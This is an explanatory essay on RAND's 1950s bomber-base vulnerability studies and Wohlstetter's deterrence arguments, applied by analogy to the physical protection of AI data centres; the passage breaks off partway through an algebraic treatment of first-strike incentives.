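# RAND's 1950s Air-Base Vulnerability Studies and the Protection of AI Data Centres

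## The bomber bases and the question RAND was asked

Between 1951 and 1958 a small team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied how well American nuclear bombers would survive a Soviet attack on their bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the work. The team compared ways of basing and sheltering the bombers by estimating how many would still be usable after an attack, and Wohlstetter came to argue that a large unprotected force could invite the attack it was meant to prevent. The studies became a model for later military analysis and helped shape the theory of nuclear deterrence. They may also be useful now, because the computers that train and run AI models sit in a small number of large, fixed sites, and data centres were attacked in a war in March 2026.

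### Strategic Air Command and its overseas bases

Strategic Air Command (SAC) held the US Air Force's long-range bombers, which around 1951 were the country's only means of delivering nuclear weapons. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's work on air bases, Vick and Ashby count nine understrength bomber groups on 18 bases in 1946. By 1955 SAC had 38 full-strength wings (its basic fighting units) on 51 bases. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), SAC's main purpose was to guard against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which the Europeans lacked the means to stop by themselves.

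Most of the force that SAC planned for the mid-1950s consisted of B-47 medium jet bombers. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) put the planned number at about 1,600, including the reconnaissance version, alongside about 300 of the much larger B-36 and about one wing of the new B-52. The B-47 had a combat radius of 1,750 nautical miles (about 3,200 kilometres), so it could fly that far to a target and still get back. The most forward of the American home bases was 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland, nearly twice as far as a B-47 could manage without more fuel, and others were more than 6,000 away.

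One alternative was to build a bomber that could make the whole trip, but cost rose faster than range. A longer-ranged aircraft had to be bigger and heavier, which would make it easier for Soviet fighters to intercept. The heavy bombers of the B-47's generation had a larger radius than the B-47, but the difference in cost was greater still. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected that none of them would reach every Soviet target from the United States unaided. SAC also planned to have about 720 tankers to refuel bombers in flight, but fuel delivered in the air cost much more than fuel pumped on the ground.

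SAC planned to keep most of its force on 30 bases in the United States in peacetime, with some units taking turns overseas. Once a war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium-bomber wings would move to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there. Roughly half of these were operating bases, where crews would keep, maintain and launch the bombers. The other half were refuelling bases, where bombers would land for only a few hours. Congress had already voted $3.5 billion for fiscal year 1952 to build bases at home and abroad along these lines.

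Bases closer to the target also allowed bombers to fly more often, because each trip was shorter. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, noted that a force overseas might mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home, or the same number with less than 40 per cent of the aircraft. How much this mattered, they wrote, depended on how the campaign developed over time. The higher sortie rate would be worth little if the aircraft did not survive the first day.

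Before 1949 no enemy could have destroyed the bases with a handful of aircraft. With ordinary bombs, an attacker usually needs many aircraft, and often repeated raids, to put a large airfield out of action. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which few Americans had thought it could make so soon. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) states that one atomic bomb, dropped from even an obsolete bomber, could destroy a great many modern jets. Wohlstetter and Hoffman's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) counts some 65 bombers and tankers on a base with a single wing.

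The overseas bases were the most exposed. The farthest forward lay 200 to 1,500 nautical miles from Soviet targets, and so no farther than that from Soviet territory. SAC planned to defend the base system with about 30 squadrons of fighter-interceptors and perhaps 40 anti-aircraft battalions. It gave much less thought to limiting the damage from bombers that got through, for example by building shelters or parking aircraft farther apart. American planners had mostly expected Soviet bombs to fall on cities and factories, as bombs had in the Second World War. Even Bernard Brodie, who edited the first book-length study of strategy in the atomic age, had in 1946 described the city as the obvious target. Zarate and Sokolski point out that he did not think of the bombers themselves as an enemy's first target.

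### RAND, the team and the documents

After the Second World War, the Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the US Air Force, wanted to keep the scientists who had helped it during the war. In March 1946 it signed a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of civilian researchers called RAND, a contraction of "research and development". The group's first publication was a preliminary design for a satellite. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit corporation, with the Air Force still its main client.

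In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered Wohlstetter, whom he had hired as a part-time consultant, an Air Force question about how SAC should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter was 37 and had studied mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory, and then worked for a firm that tried and failed to mass-produce prefabricated houses. Zarate and Sokolski report that he at first took the question for a routine logistics problem, but changed his mind after thinking it over for a weekend.

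The question of where to base the bombers grew beyond logistics, probably because a base near the targets saves fuel, tankers and flying time but is also near the enemy's airfields. A planner who counts only the cost of getting bombers to their targets will therefore tend to pick the bases that an enemy can most easily destroy.

Three others shared responsibility for the main report: the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. They relied heavily on colleagues' work. J. J. O'Sullivan, for instance, supplied construction data and studied how quickly a damaged base could return to use, and a separate team under R. L. Belzer confirmed the results on the vulnerability of bombers in the United States. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, asked RAND to speed up the study.

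The results came out in five main documents, which specialists still cite by RAND's own numbers. (R stood for a report, D for an internal document and P for a paper.)

- R-244-S, *The Selection of Strategic Air Bases*, March 1953: a Top Secret summary of 32 pages, which the team then spent months explaining to Air Force officers.
- R-266, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, April 1954: the full analysis, some 400 pages long, which favoured operating bases in the United States with refuelling bases overseas.
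- D-2270, *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, 1954: a short, tentative paper by Wohlstetter and Hoffman on how bombers might survive intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning.
- R-290, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, September 1956: a second large study, with some fifty recommendations, on the bombers based at home and the coming missile threat.
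- P-1472, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, November 1958: an essay by Wohlstetter alone on what deterrence requires, of which the journal *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959.

The first two reports dealt with bomber attacks on bombers. They concentrated on the overseas bases because, as RAND later explained, these were then the most critical weak point. By 1956 both sides were adding hydrogen bombs to their arsenals, the Soviet Union had begun series production of long-range bombers, and US intelligence expected Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Distance from the Soviet Union no longer gave much protection, and the team turned to bases inside the United States.

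### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing an opponent that he would lose more from retaliation than he would gain. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's forces before he can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with the forces that survive a first strike. Zarate and Sokolski credit Wohlstetter and his colleagues with coining the terms "first strike" and "second strike".

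Suppose a country keeps all 100 of its bombers on two airfields. If it attacks first, it can use all 100, but if the enemy attacks first, two well-aimed atomic bombs may leave it with none. That country has no second-strike capability. A neighbour with 30 bombers, 20 of which would survive any attack the enemy could mount, is much better able to deter an attack.

RAND argued in 1956 that deterrence depended on the force that remained after an attack, and on whether the Soviet leaders knew that it would remain. Matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was therefore, in RAND's view, strictly speaking irrelevant. The common view in the 1950s was that a country with nuclear weapons, or at least with more and better bombers than its rival, could deter an attack more or less automatically. The RAND team did not claim to know how many bombers the United States needed, but it concluded that at every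 level of spending it had examined, about 5 per cent should go on making sure that a significant part of the force survived.

### What an AI computing cluster is

An AI computing cluster is many smaller computers working as one very large one. It runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and join them with a fast network, so that many thousands of chips can work on a single problem. The largest clusters use as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the site needs a cooling plant as well as a power supply. Even undamaged chips will stop if the power, cooling or network fails. "Compute" is the usual word for the stock of these chips together with the power and networks they need.

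Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, the chips process an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and adjust the model slightly after each batch, often for weeks or months. This produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which its owner can copy like any other file. A large training run needs many chips working in close coordination, and operators save copies of the half-trained weights at intervals so that they can resume after a fault. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. It is easier to spread out, since separate copies of the same weights can serve different users from different places. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few disks and can be stored in several places at once, whereas a data centre that loses chips needs newly manufactured ones to replace them.

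### A method and a conclusion

Two things in the RAND studies might apply to sites like these, and they should be kept separate because either could hold without the other.

Wohlstetter and colleagues gave their report two objectives. The first was to develop a general method for measuring the vulnerability of bases, and the second was to apply it to the bombers of 1956 to 1961. The analyst takes a planned system of sites, works out what an opponent could plausibly send against it, estimates what would still function afterwards, and compares the result with what a different arrangement would give for the same money. Little of this is specific to airfields, so an analyst could use the same method for oil refineries or racks of chips, given decent data on how they break and how long they take to repair.

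The other is the conclusion that a vulnerable force invites attack. Vick and Ashby observe that R-266 detailed how SAC could lose its bombers but did not explicitly discuss the strategic consequences, which they say Wohlstetter did in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Four years before that essay, however, Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already called a vulnerable SAC "an urgent invitation" in D-2270. In 1956 RAND explained that if the American force was large but unprotected, the Soviet Union could win "if and only if" it struck first, and so would have a strong reason to do so.

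That second step needs a claim about what the attacker wants, which no estimate of damage can supply. In a passage of the 1956 report that Zarate and Sokolski reproduce, the team warned that its results did not mean a Russian attack was imminent, since that was a matter of Soviet intention, not capability. The motive for attacking bombers was at least easy to describe, because an attacker who destroyed them on the ground would escape their retaliation. A cluster that trains AI models does not retaliate against anyone by itself, so an attacker would need some other reason to think that destroying it would make him safer.

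## Protecting bombers on the ground

### Five steps from raid to damage

To estimate how many bombers would survive an attack on their bases, Wohlstetter and colleagues divided the attack into five steps and made a separate estimate for each.

1. The raid. How many aircraft and bombs could the enemy send against a given set of bases, and of what types?
2. Penetration. How likely were the attackers to get through the defences and drop their bombs, and could they come back?
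3. The elements at risk. Which aircraft, people, supplies and equipment would be on the base when the bombs fell?
4. Physical fragility. How much of this would a bomb of a given size and accuracy destroy?
5. The effect on operations. What could the base still do afterwards?

The first four steps give the expected loss of aircraft by multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker sends two bombers to each base and that each has a 70 per cent chance of getting through. Ninety per cent of the defender's aircraft are on the base, and one bomb destroys 85 per cent of whatever is there. The chance that at least one bomber gets through is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 70 per cent of the force. If better fighters halved each bomber's chance of getting through, the loss would fall to about 44 per cent. If the defences stayed the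 same but only 15 per cent of the aircraft were still on the base when the attack came, the loss would fall to about 12 per cent.

For the United States, the main case RAND's team studied was a single mass raid at high altitude in 1956, with 120 atomic bombs meant for SAC, or four for each of its 30 home bases. The team estimated that SAC would lose 75 to 85 per cent of its medium bombers without adequate warning, but less than 20 per cent with it.

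The fourth step left little room for improvement. The calculation used bombs of 40 kilotons (equal to 40,000 tons of TNT), between two and three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft, buildings, supplies and people exposed on a typical base, even with aim so poor that half the bombs missed by more than 4,000 feet (1.2 kilometres). No existing SAC base was designed to limit damage from an atomic attack. Builders had followed money-saving rules that put aircraft close together and buildings near the best aiming point.

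No one could check figures like these by experiment, and the team admitted that it had no reliable knowledge of what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so it ran the calculation for different numbers of bombs and chances of delivery. The gap between the two results is wide enough that fairly large errors in the inputs would not close it.

### Warning and evacuation

The team ranked evacuation first, and SAC already had a plan for it. After a warning, crews would assemble, load enough equipment for a month's operations and fly overseas to begin the war. If there was no time for this, skeleton crews would take up every aircraft that could fly and circle in safe areas until the danger had passed.

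SAC would have little time to evacuate its bombers. Eighteen of the 30 home bases lay near a coast or the Canadian border, close enough to the edge of the radar network to get less than two hours' warning, and some would get less than one. Wohlstetter and colleagues wanted more radar and wanted to move some units inland, but several of their proposals were procedural and cost very little. They wanted SAC to evacuate bombers without first preparing them for war, which took longer. A running statistical count of unidentified aircraft on the radar screens would trigger the evacuation automatically. This trigger could be more sensitive than the one for a national air-raid alert, because a national alert would disrupt civilian life. SAC might set it so that false alarms sent the bombers up two or three times a year, as practice. They also proposed keeping a minimum crew on hand at all times at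 bases with poor warning, and building extra taxiways so that ground crews could tow away aircraft that could not fly.

This would not work overseas. Warning times were too short, and about five-sixths of the bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar cover was thin. An enemy so close could also exhaust the crews with feints. The nearest equivalent was to keep bombers off those bases except for brief stops. An aircraft could safely spend two or three hours on a refuelling base near Soviet territory, and longer on a remote one. If SAC varied its timing and left dummy B-47s on the empty fields, an attacker would have to guess which bases were worth attacking.

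The team ranked both methods highest because their effectiveness depended little on the enemy's forces. An attacker who doubles the number or size of his bombs gains little if the aircraft have already left. Each method that left the bombers on the base would lose its benefit after some foreseeable improvement in Soviet forces.

### Dispersal

Dispersal can raise the fraction of a force that survives an attack, even if the force and the strength of each site stay the same. Suppose an attacker has ten shots, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the site it is aimed at. If the force is spread evenly over 10 sites, he can fire one shot at each and expect to destroy eight, leaving 20 per cent of the force. If the defender spreads the same force evenly over 40 sites, the attacker can still expect to destroy only eight, leaving 80 per cent.

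The attacker can then buy 30 more shots. With 40 shots for 40 sites, the survival fraction is back at 20 per cent, and the defender has paid for 30 extra sites. The success of dispersal therefore depends on whether a site costs more than a shot and on which side can add to its stock faster. A bomber base needed runways, fuel stores, workshops and staff, while the Soviet Union was already producing atomic bombs in growing numbers.

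Wohlstetter and colleagues reached much the same view using real costs. They found that at overseas bases, where evacuation was not available, dispersal allowed more aircraft to survive across a considerable range of Soviet bomb numbers, even though the money spent on bases meant buying fewer aircraft. However, dispersal would help very little if the Soviet Union had more bombs than expected, and the number was bound to rise. In the United States, where evacuation was possible, running bombers from many smaller bases tended to cost more than the aircraft it saved. They did recommend preparing spare airfields for emergencies, which is much cheaper than staffing and equipping a base all year round.

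Another option was to move bases farther from the Soviet Union. This reduced the number of trips Soviet bombers could make in a week, which helped against ordinary bombs. But one atomic bomb was enough to destroy the aircraft parked at a base, so the attacker had no need to return.

### Hardening, active defence and recuperation

The attacker could counter hardening, and dispersal within a base, by using a bigger bomb. Parking aircraft around the edge of the large French Moroccan bases would halve the expected losses from a 100-kiloton bomb, but the team judged such methods inadequate for bombers because the Soviet Union would soon have much larger weapons. It favoured hardening things that could not fly away, such as fuel systems and the base's own defences, and found this worth the money even against hydrogen bombs.

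Active defence looked better in theory. Some anti-aircraft weapons then under development would have cut losses considerably, but they would probably not reach the overseas bases by 1956. Buying more of the weapons already on order would save about as much as it cost. The larger problem was that the weapons' success depended on how high the attackers flew, how many came at once and whether they jammed the radar, all of which the attacker would choose. The team called it very risky to rely mainly on active defence.

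Recuperation belongs to the fifth step, and some of it, such as stocking spare parts, was very cheap. An atomic blast would damage only the weaker parts of many aircraft, such as control surfaces, bomb-bay doors and plastic fittings. Bases kept few of these parts in stock because they rarely wear out in normal use. Without replacements, an otherwise usable aircraft might sit idle for weeks or possibly months. The team also recommended repair teams, duplicates of vital facilities, and spare airfields where crews could wait while radioactivity at the home base declined.

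None of these measures was enough alone, and the team expected most of them to work better together. In the team's analysis, adding radar, fighters, local defences, shelters and wider spacing to the overseas operating bases raised the cost of each bomber SAC bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. But the improved bases were still sensitive to the size of the Soviet attack, which was one reason the team preferred to operate the bombers from the United States and use overseas bases only for refuelling.

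### Attacks that went around the defences

R-290, the 1956 study, gave more attention to the first two steps, the raid and its penetration. Official war games had usually ended with the United States in ruins but SAC still able to retaliate. RAND objected that the games' designers took warning for granted. They wanted to exercise the air defences, so they had the enemy fly straight into them, whereas a sensible enemy would fly over, under or around them. The team, which included meteorologists, engineers and Air Force officers with bomber experience, used maps to work through many attacks, with their routes, altitudes, winds and navigation points. The table gives six of these attacks.

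| Year of attack | Attacking force | Approach | Estimated result for SAC in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 56 bombers | Mostly singly, at night, through gaps in radar cover | 86 per cent of bombers damaged or destroyed |
| 1956 | 148 bombers | Low, avoiding radar; about 30 minutes' warning on average | 95 per cent of aircraft lost |
| 1956 | 300 bombers | Fairly direct | 37 per cent of aircraft evacuate, hardly any ready to fight |
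| 1961 | 500 bombers | Direct, across the northern radar line; over four hours' warning on average | Most aircraft survive, but only 12 per cent leave combat ready |
| 1961 | 300 bombers | Around the end of the radar line; under an hour's warning at most bases | Just over 30 per cent of bombers survive, a few per cent combat ready |
| 1961 | 250 missiles | Almost no warning; a third of SAC on 15-minute alert | About 70 per cent of bombers and tankers damaged |

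The attack with 500 bombers is the most straightforward of the 1961 cases and perhaps the most informative. The bombers cross the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radars then under construction across the far north of the continent, which gives SAC hours of warning. The team made optimistic assumptions about the defences, but about 120 attackers still reached their targets. Most of SAC's aircraft would have left by then, but a combat-ready bomber needs a full crew and a working bombing system, and at the 1956 pace preparing one took many hours. Aircraft that left before they were ready would land wherever they could, short of fuel, ground crews, parts and in some cases bombs. A second wave could then attack the fields where they had gathered. The number of aircraft that escaped would therefore greatly overstate what SAC could do next.

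In the raid by 56 bombers, the attackers exploit both the radar and the system for identifying aircraft. Their routes avoid places where someone might notice them, such as the New England fishing grounds. All but four of the bombers approach the United States alone and very high before coming in lower over land. Some come in over the Gulf of Mexico, where no one was required to report unknown aircraft to the higher air-defence headquarters. On the night of the attack, the defenders would see only a slight rise in the usual number of unidentified aircraft, and only one of these would appear early enough to be a useful warning.

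Such a raid would have been difficult to fly, because dozens of crews had to cross thousands of miles in the dark and arrive at nearly the same moment. RAND allowed for breakdowns, navigation errors and failed bombs, but its view that the attacks were well within Soviet abilities was still a judgement. The estimates of Soviet numbers, which the team described as moderate, also turned out too high for 1961. The Soviet Union then had fewer than 200 heavy bombers and at most a few dozen intercontinental missiles, so it could not have carried out the 1961 attacks in the table. The two smallest raids required much less, so they are stronger evidence that the warning system had gaps.

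### The 1956 programme

Planned spending on SAC and its defence came to nearly $70 billion over six years, and the fifty or so measures RAND recommended would add $3.4 billion, or about 5 per cent. Only $60 million of this had to be committed in the first year, mostly for research, tests and negotiations that would take a long time to produce results.

The measures fell into four groups. About half the money, $1.73 billion, was for measures, mostly aircraft shelters, that would force the enemy to send a larger raid, which the defenders would be more likely to notice. Another $848 million would improve warning, chiefly by moving units away from the coasts, but also by extending the radar line south, preferably through Mexico. With these changes, the average time between attackers first crossing the continental radar boundary and dropping the first bombs would rise from 45 minutes to more than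 two hours. About $357 million would go towards faster reaction, and $465 million towards helping SAC recover and strike back after an attack.

Early signs of an attack are ambiguous, and a commander who waits until he is certain may wait too long. In its proposals for faster reaction, the team concluded that SAC had to respond to some false alarms, since otherwise nobody could be sure that it would respond to a real attack. The response therefore had to be reversible. Bombers would take off on weak evidence, fly to a set point, and turn for home unless they received a further order to go on. The team called this a fail-safe procedure, because a breakdown in communications would bring the bombers home instead of starting a war. To reduce false alarms, the team suggested statistical tests that factories used to check product quality, a subject Wohlstetter knew from his wartime job.

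The team also proposed a bomb alarm. Sensors at every SAC base would immediately report a nuclear explosion to all the other bases, so if the strikes were even slightly staggered, the bases not yet hit would have some warning. The alarm would cost about $3 million to develop and install, which made it one of the cheapest items on the list.

For recovery, the planners looked beyond SAC's own bases to every military and civilian airfield with a long enough runway. There were so many that even a very large attack meant to crater runways would spare more than half of those where a fully loaded bomber could take off. Fallout was a worse danger, and it shifted with the wind, so pilots would need to learn after the attack which fields were safe. The team therefore asked for radiation monitors at the airfields and for mobile command posts.

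RAND also calculated what the same $3.4 billion would achieve if spent entirely on one measure. Dispersal would put SAC on 126 bases and double the number of its bombers that survived an attack by 300 enemy bombers, but a somewhat larger attack would cancel the gain. Anti-aircraft missiles would stop almost all of 500 bombers flying at medium height without jamming the radar, but far fewer if the bombers used decoys and jamming. The money could instead raise the share of aircraft kept in the air at all times from 4 to 9 per cent.

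### Shelters against missiles

R-266 rejected shelters for bombers, but two years later the team made them the most expensive part of its programme because of the intercontinental missile. It would arrive with so little warning that evacuation might fail. But early missiles would also be very inaccurate, and shelters could protect bombers from missiles that missed.

Wohlstetter and Hoffman had explained the principle in 1954 with a standard formula for the chance that a single weapon destroys a small target:

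P = 1 − (1/2)^((R/E)²)

Here R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and E is the circular error probable, the distance within which half of the weapons land. The example was a missile with a 500-kiloton warhead and an error of three nautical miles (5.6 kilometres). Against a bomber in the open, the lethal radius was about 17,400 feet (5.3 kilometres), so R/E was close to 1 and the chance of destroying the bomber was about one in two.

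An underground shelter able to withstand a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch reduced the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet, a fifth of the error. Because the formula squares the ratio of radius to error, the chance of destroying the bomber falls much further than the radius, to a little under 3 per cent. An attacker who wanted an 80 per cent chance of destroying one aircraft would need three missiles if it was unsheltered and about sixty if it was sheltered. If only the crater itself could destroy the shelter, the lethal radius would be about 600 feet and the chance less than one in a thousand.

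This is why the team treated hardening differently from dispersal. A good shelter may force the attacker to buy dozens more missiles, rather than the one or two that a new site would require. By 1956 RAND was recommending shelters that could withstand 200 pounds per square inch. It estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy 80 per cent of an unprotected SAC with 250 early missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead, but would need 16,800 if the bombers were in such shelters. A shelter for one B-52 would cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $900,000 for one a quarter as strong, so the extra protection was fairly cheap.

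The advantage depended on the missile's poor aim. Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that a single 25-megaton bomb dropped from an aircraft, with an error of 1,500 feet, could be expected to destroy 33 of the 65 planes on even their strongest base. Shelters would therefore do little against bombers, just as evacuation would do little against missiles. An attacker might also use both weapons, sending missiles first so that fallout could keep crews in their shelters for hours. RAND estimated that the attacking bombers would then reach more than a third of the bases before the aircraft there could leave. In response, the team proposed a shelter whose roof opened in one minute and whose lift raised the aircraft in another, with a film of running water to wash fallout off the pavement.

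Missiles would also become more accurate. Before construction had started, Wohlstetter and Hoffman acknowledged that they expected their defence to last until about the end of the 1960s.

### What the Air Force did

It is hard to say how much of this the Air Force owed to RAND, because it was already doing some of it. SAC had written the evacuation plan, and its heavy bombers already operated from home and stopped overseas only on the way. From early 1954 the Air Force also planned to operate some medium-bomber wings this way. The RAND team had been briefing officers since spring 1953, and an Air Staff committee had reported on its findings that September, so the advice may well have helped. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile. They also described their preferred system as a moderate extension of bases the Air Force had already planned.

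RAND listed several other studies that had reached similar conclusions about SAC's vulnerability, including one by the Air Defense Command in 1953 and another by Air Force analysts in 1954.

By the time R-290 appeared, the Air Force was planning to expand from 29 home bases to 55, store bombs on the bases, put anti-aircraft missiles at about 36 of them and keep a third of the bombers on alert. The team thought each of these measures useful but insufficient. Many of the new bases, for instance, would lie outside the warning network or close to its edge. R-290 noted that the Air Force was already carrying out some of the team's recommendations.

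Over the next few years the Air Force adopted some of the team's other proposals. SAC introduced the fail-safe procedure, probably the clearest case of an idea it got from the team, and a network of bomb alarms went into service in the early 1960s. By 1960 about a third of the bombers stood ready to take off within 15 minutes, but this was SAC's own plan. The team had supported an alert but warned against depending on it, because a missile attack might give less than 15 minutes' notice.

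The Air Force departed from the team's advice on other points. It never built blast shelters for its bombers, though from the early 1960s it kept missiles in hardened underground silos. SAC came to rely on refuelling in the air, which the team had rejected as the main method because of its cost, and the Air Force bought more than 700 KC-135 jet tankers. For much of the 1960s it also kept about a dozen armed B-52s in the air at all times, although the team had dismissed a larger version of that idea as futile.

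The team probably influenced how the Air Force judged its plans more than it influenced any particular item in them. Officers had already considered evacuation, dispersal and anti-aircraft guns, but the team put them all into one calculation and asked how the enemy could counter each one.

### The attack on Russian bombers in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several of Russia's long-range bomber bases with small explosive drones. Agents had hidden the drones in the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried near the airfields, where the drones took off. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. Satellite images and video confirm only about a dozen aircraft destroyed or badly damaged, nearly all of them Tu-95 and Tu-22M bombers, at Olenya in the Arctic north-west and Belaya in Siberia. American officials similarly estimated that around ten were destroyed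 and perhaps twenty hit. The Tu-95, which NATO calls the Bear, is the type that RAND's analysts had imagined flying around the American radar line in 1961.

The five steps describe the attack rather well. The raid was small and cheap, and it avoided the air defences by starting inside them. Belaya is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, but that distance protected it only against weapons that had to fly the whole way. The bombers stood in the open, and there were at most a few minutes to move them. A few kilograms of explosive are enough to set a fuelled aircraft on fire. Recuperation was hardly possible, since Russia stopped building both types of bomber in the early 1990s.

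Spacing and shelters work differently against drones than they did against atomic bombs. Parking aircraft farther apart on the airfield does little, because each drone targets a single aircraft. But shelters are much easier to build. RAND's had to withstand an enormous explosion, probably some way off, whereas a drone's explosion is very small, though it happens within a metre or so of the target. An ordinary hangar with a solid roof would probably have saved many of these bombers.

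Dispersal over several bases seems to have helped. The attackers are confirmed to have damaged bombers at only two of the targeted bases, and one lorry burned before its drones could reach their target. The confirmed losses were perhaps a tenth of Russia's long-range bombers. They were also a much smaller share of Russia's power to retaliate than SAC's bombers were of America's in 1956, because most Russian nuclear warheads are on land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

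## The argument that an unprotected force invites surprise attack

RAND's damage estimates could not show whether the Soviet Union would want to attack an unprotected bomber force. Wohlstetter took up that question in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which he finished in November 1958, a year after the launch of Sputnik. Most Western writers still thought deterrence was more or less automatic. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, had compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. The diplomat George Kennan called American worry about surprise attack obsessive. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel Prize-winning British physicist who had advised the armed forces during the Second World War, suggested working out how little the West needed to do to keep the peace.

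### The premises

Wohlstetter's case against this view needs five premises.

1. What deters an attacker is the force left after his attack, not the force that existed before it.
2. In the 1960s the Soviet Union would be able to attack with little or no warning and destroy most of an unprotected American force.
3. The few bombers and missiles left might do no more damage than Soviet leaders were willing to accept.
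4. At some moments Soviet leaders might see more danger in waiting than in attacking.
5. They would compare the two risks and choose the smaller.

Wohlstetter illustrated the first premise with an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles would still be insane to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombers would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of them surviving at about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate places in shelters that would be destroyed only if they lay within a bomb's crater. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile needs only about a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it to produce such odds.

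The second premise held only if the Soviet Union could hit many distant bases at nearly the same moment. The columnist Joseph Alsop thought this impossible, claiming that there were at least 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries alone. Wohlstetter replied that this figure was more than ten times too high, and that a great power could afford a thousand missiles anyway.

General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, raised a better objection in 1959. He argued that if Soviet missiles hit the overseas bases first, the explosions would warn the United States. If all the missiles were timed to land together, those bound for the United States would have to launch first, and the crews on Okinawa could destroy the remaining launch sites before the Soviet Union fired at Okinawa. Wohlstetter worked through the timing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of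 Overseas Bases* (1960). A missile from Vladivostok would take about 24 minutes to reach San Francisco on a low path, and radar in Alaska might detect it after 11. The missile for Okinawa would launch three minutes after that detection. The Americans would have those three minutes to interpret the radar signal, decide on war, send the order, launch their missiles and hit Vladivostok, and the flight alone would take longer.

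He supported the third premise by pointing out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. Its leaders might be confident of losing considerably fewer if they struck first and prepared their cities. For the fourth, he listed situations that could make waiting look dangerous: a disastrous defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe that might spread to the Soviet Union, or fear of an American attack.

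RAND's 1956 statement that the enemy could win "if and only if he struck first" is a shorter version of the argument. On this account, the enemy has an opportunity to win by striking first and a reason to hurry, because he cannot win otherwise. But the statement omits the possibility of no war at all, which a Soviet leader might prefer to any victory. The fourth premise addresses that possibility, which makes the later essay's argument stronger but also more dependent on guesses about Soviet politics.

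### Six obstacles to retaliation

Surviving the attack was only one of six obstacles that Wohlstetter said a retaliating force had to overcome. He looked at how the weapons of the day would fare against each.

| Obstacle | Weapons likely to have trouble there |
|---|---|
| Operating safely in peacetime at a cost the country can bear | Bombers kept constantly in the air; missiles carried about on lorries |
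| Surviving the attack | Bombers on ground alert, if the attack comes from missiles at sea |
| Making the decision to retaliate and passing it on | Polaris submarines and airborne bombers, which depend on long-distance radio |
| Reaching enemy territory with enough fuel | Medium bombers that need tankers or overseas bases |
| Getting past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile weapons | Small missiles such as Minuteman and Polaris, which can carry few decoys |
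| Destroying the target despite shelters | The same small missiles, because of their low accuracy and payload |

Losses compound across successive obstacles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 weapons and loses 30 per cent of what remains at each of the last five obstacles. About 170 weapons destroy their targets. If a surprise attack raises the loss at the second obstacle to 90 per cent and the other rates stay the same, about 24 do.

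Spending to overcome one obstacle also leaves less money for the others. A country that keeps many bombers in the air can afford fewer in total, and a small wave is easier to shoot down. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker had an advantage of ten to one or better, so adding squadrons was a poor form of protection.

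He also thought Western analysts assumed Soviet strategies that were convenient for the West, a complaint RAND had made about the official war games. He called these "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". A sensible attacker would study all six obstacles and design his forces to make the worst of them harder for the defender to overcome.

The last two obstacles turned out to be smaller than Wohlstetter feared, at least for missiles. The Soviet Union built very large defences against bombers, but its only working defence against intercontinental missiles covered the area around Moscow. Wohlstetter had calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters and more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. The Soviet Union never sheltered most of its city population.

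### When an attack pays

Wohlstetter compared the risks in words. The RAND economist Ellsberg (1960) turned part of that comparison into algebra in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. In slightly different notation from his, let W be the value to a country of continued peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which the other side strikes first. Let q be the country's own estimate of the chance that the other side will strike if the country waits.

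If the country attacks, it gets F. If it waits, it gets W with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. Attacking is therefore better when

F > (1 − q)W + qS

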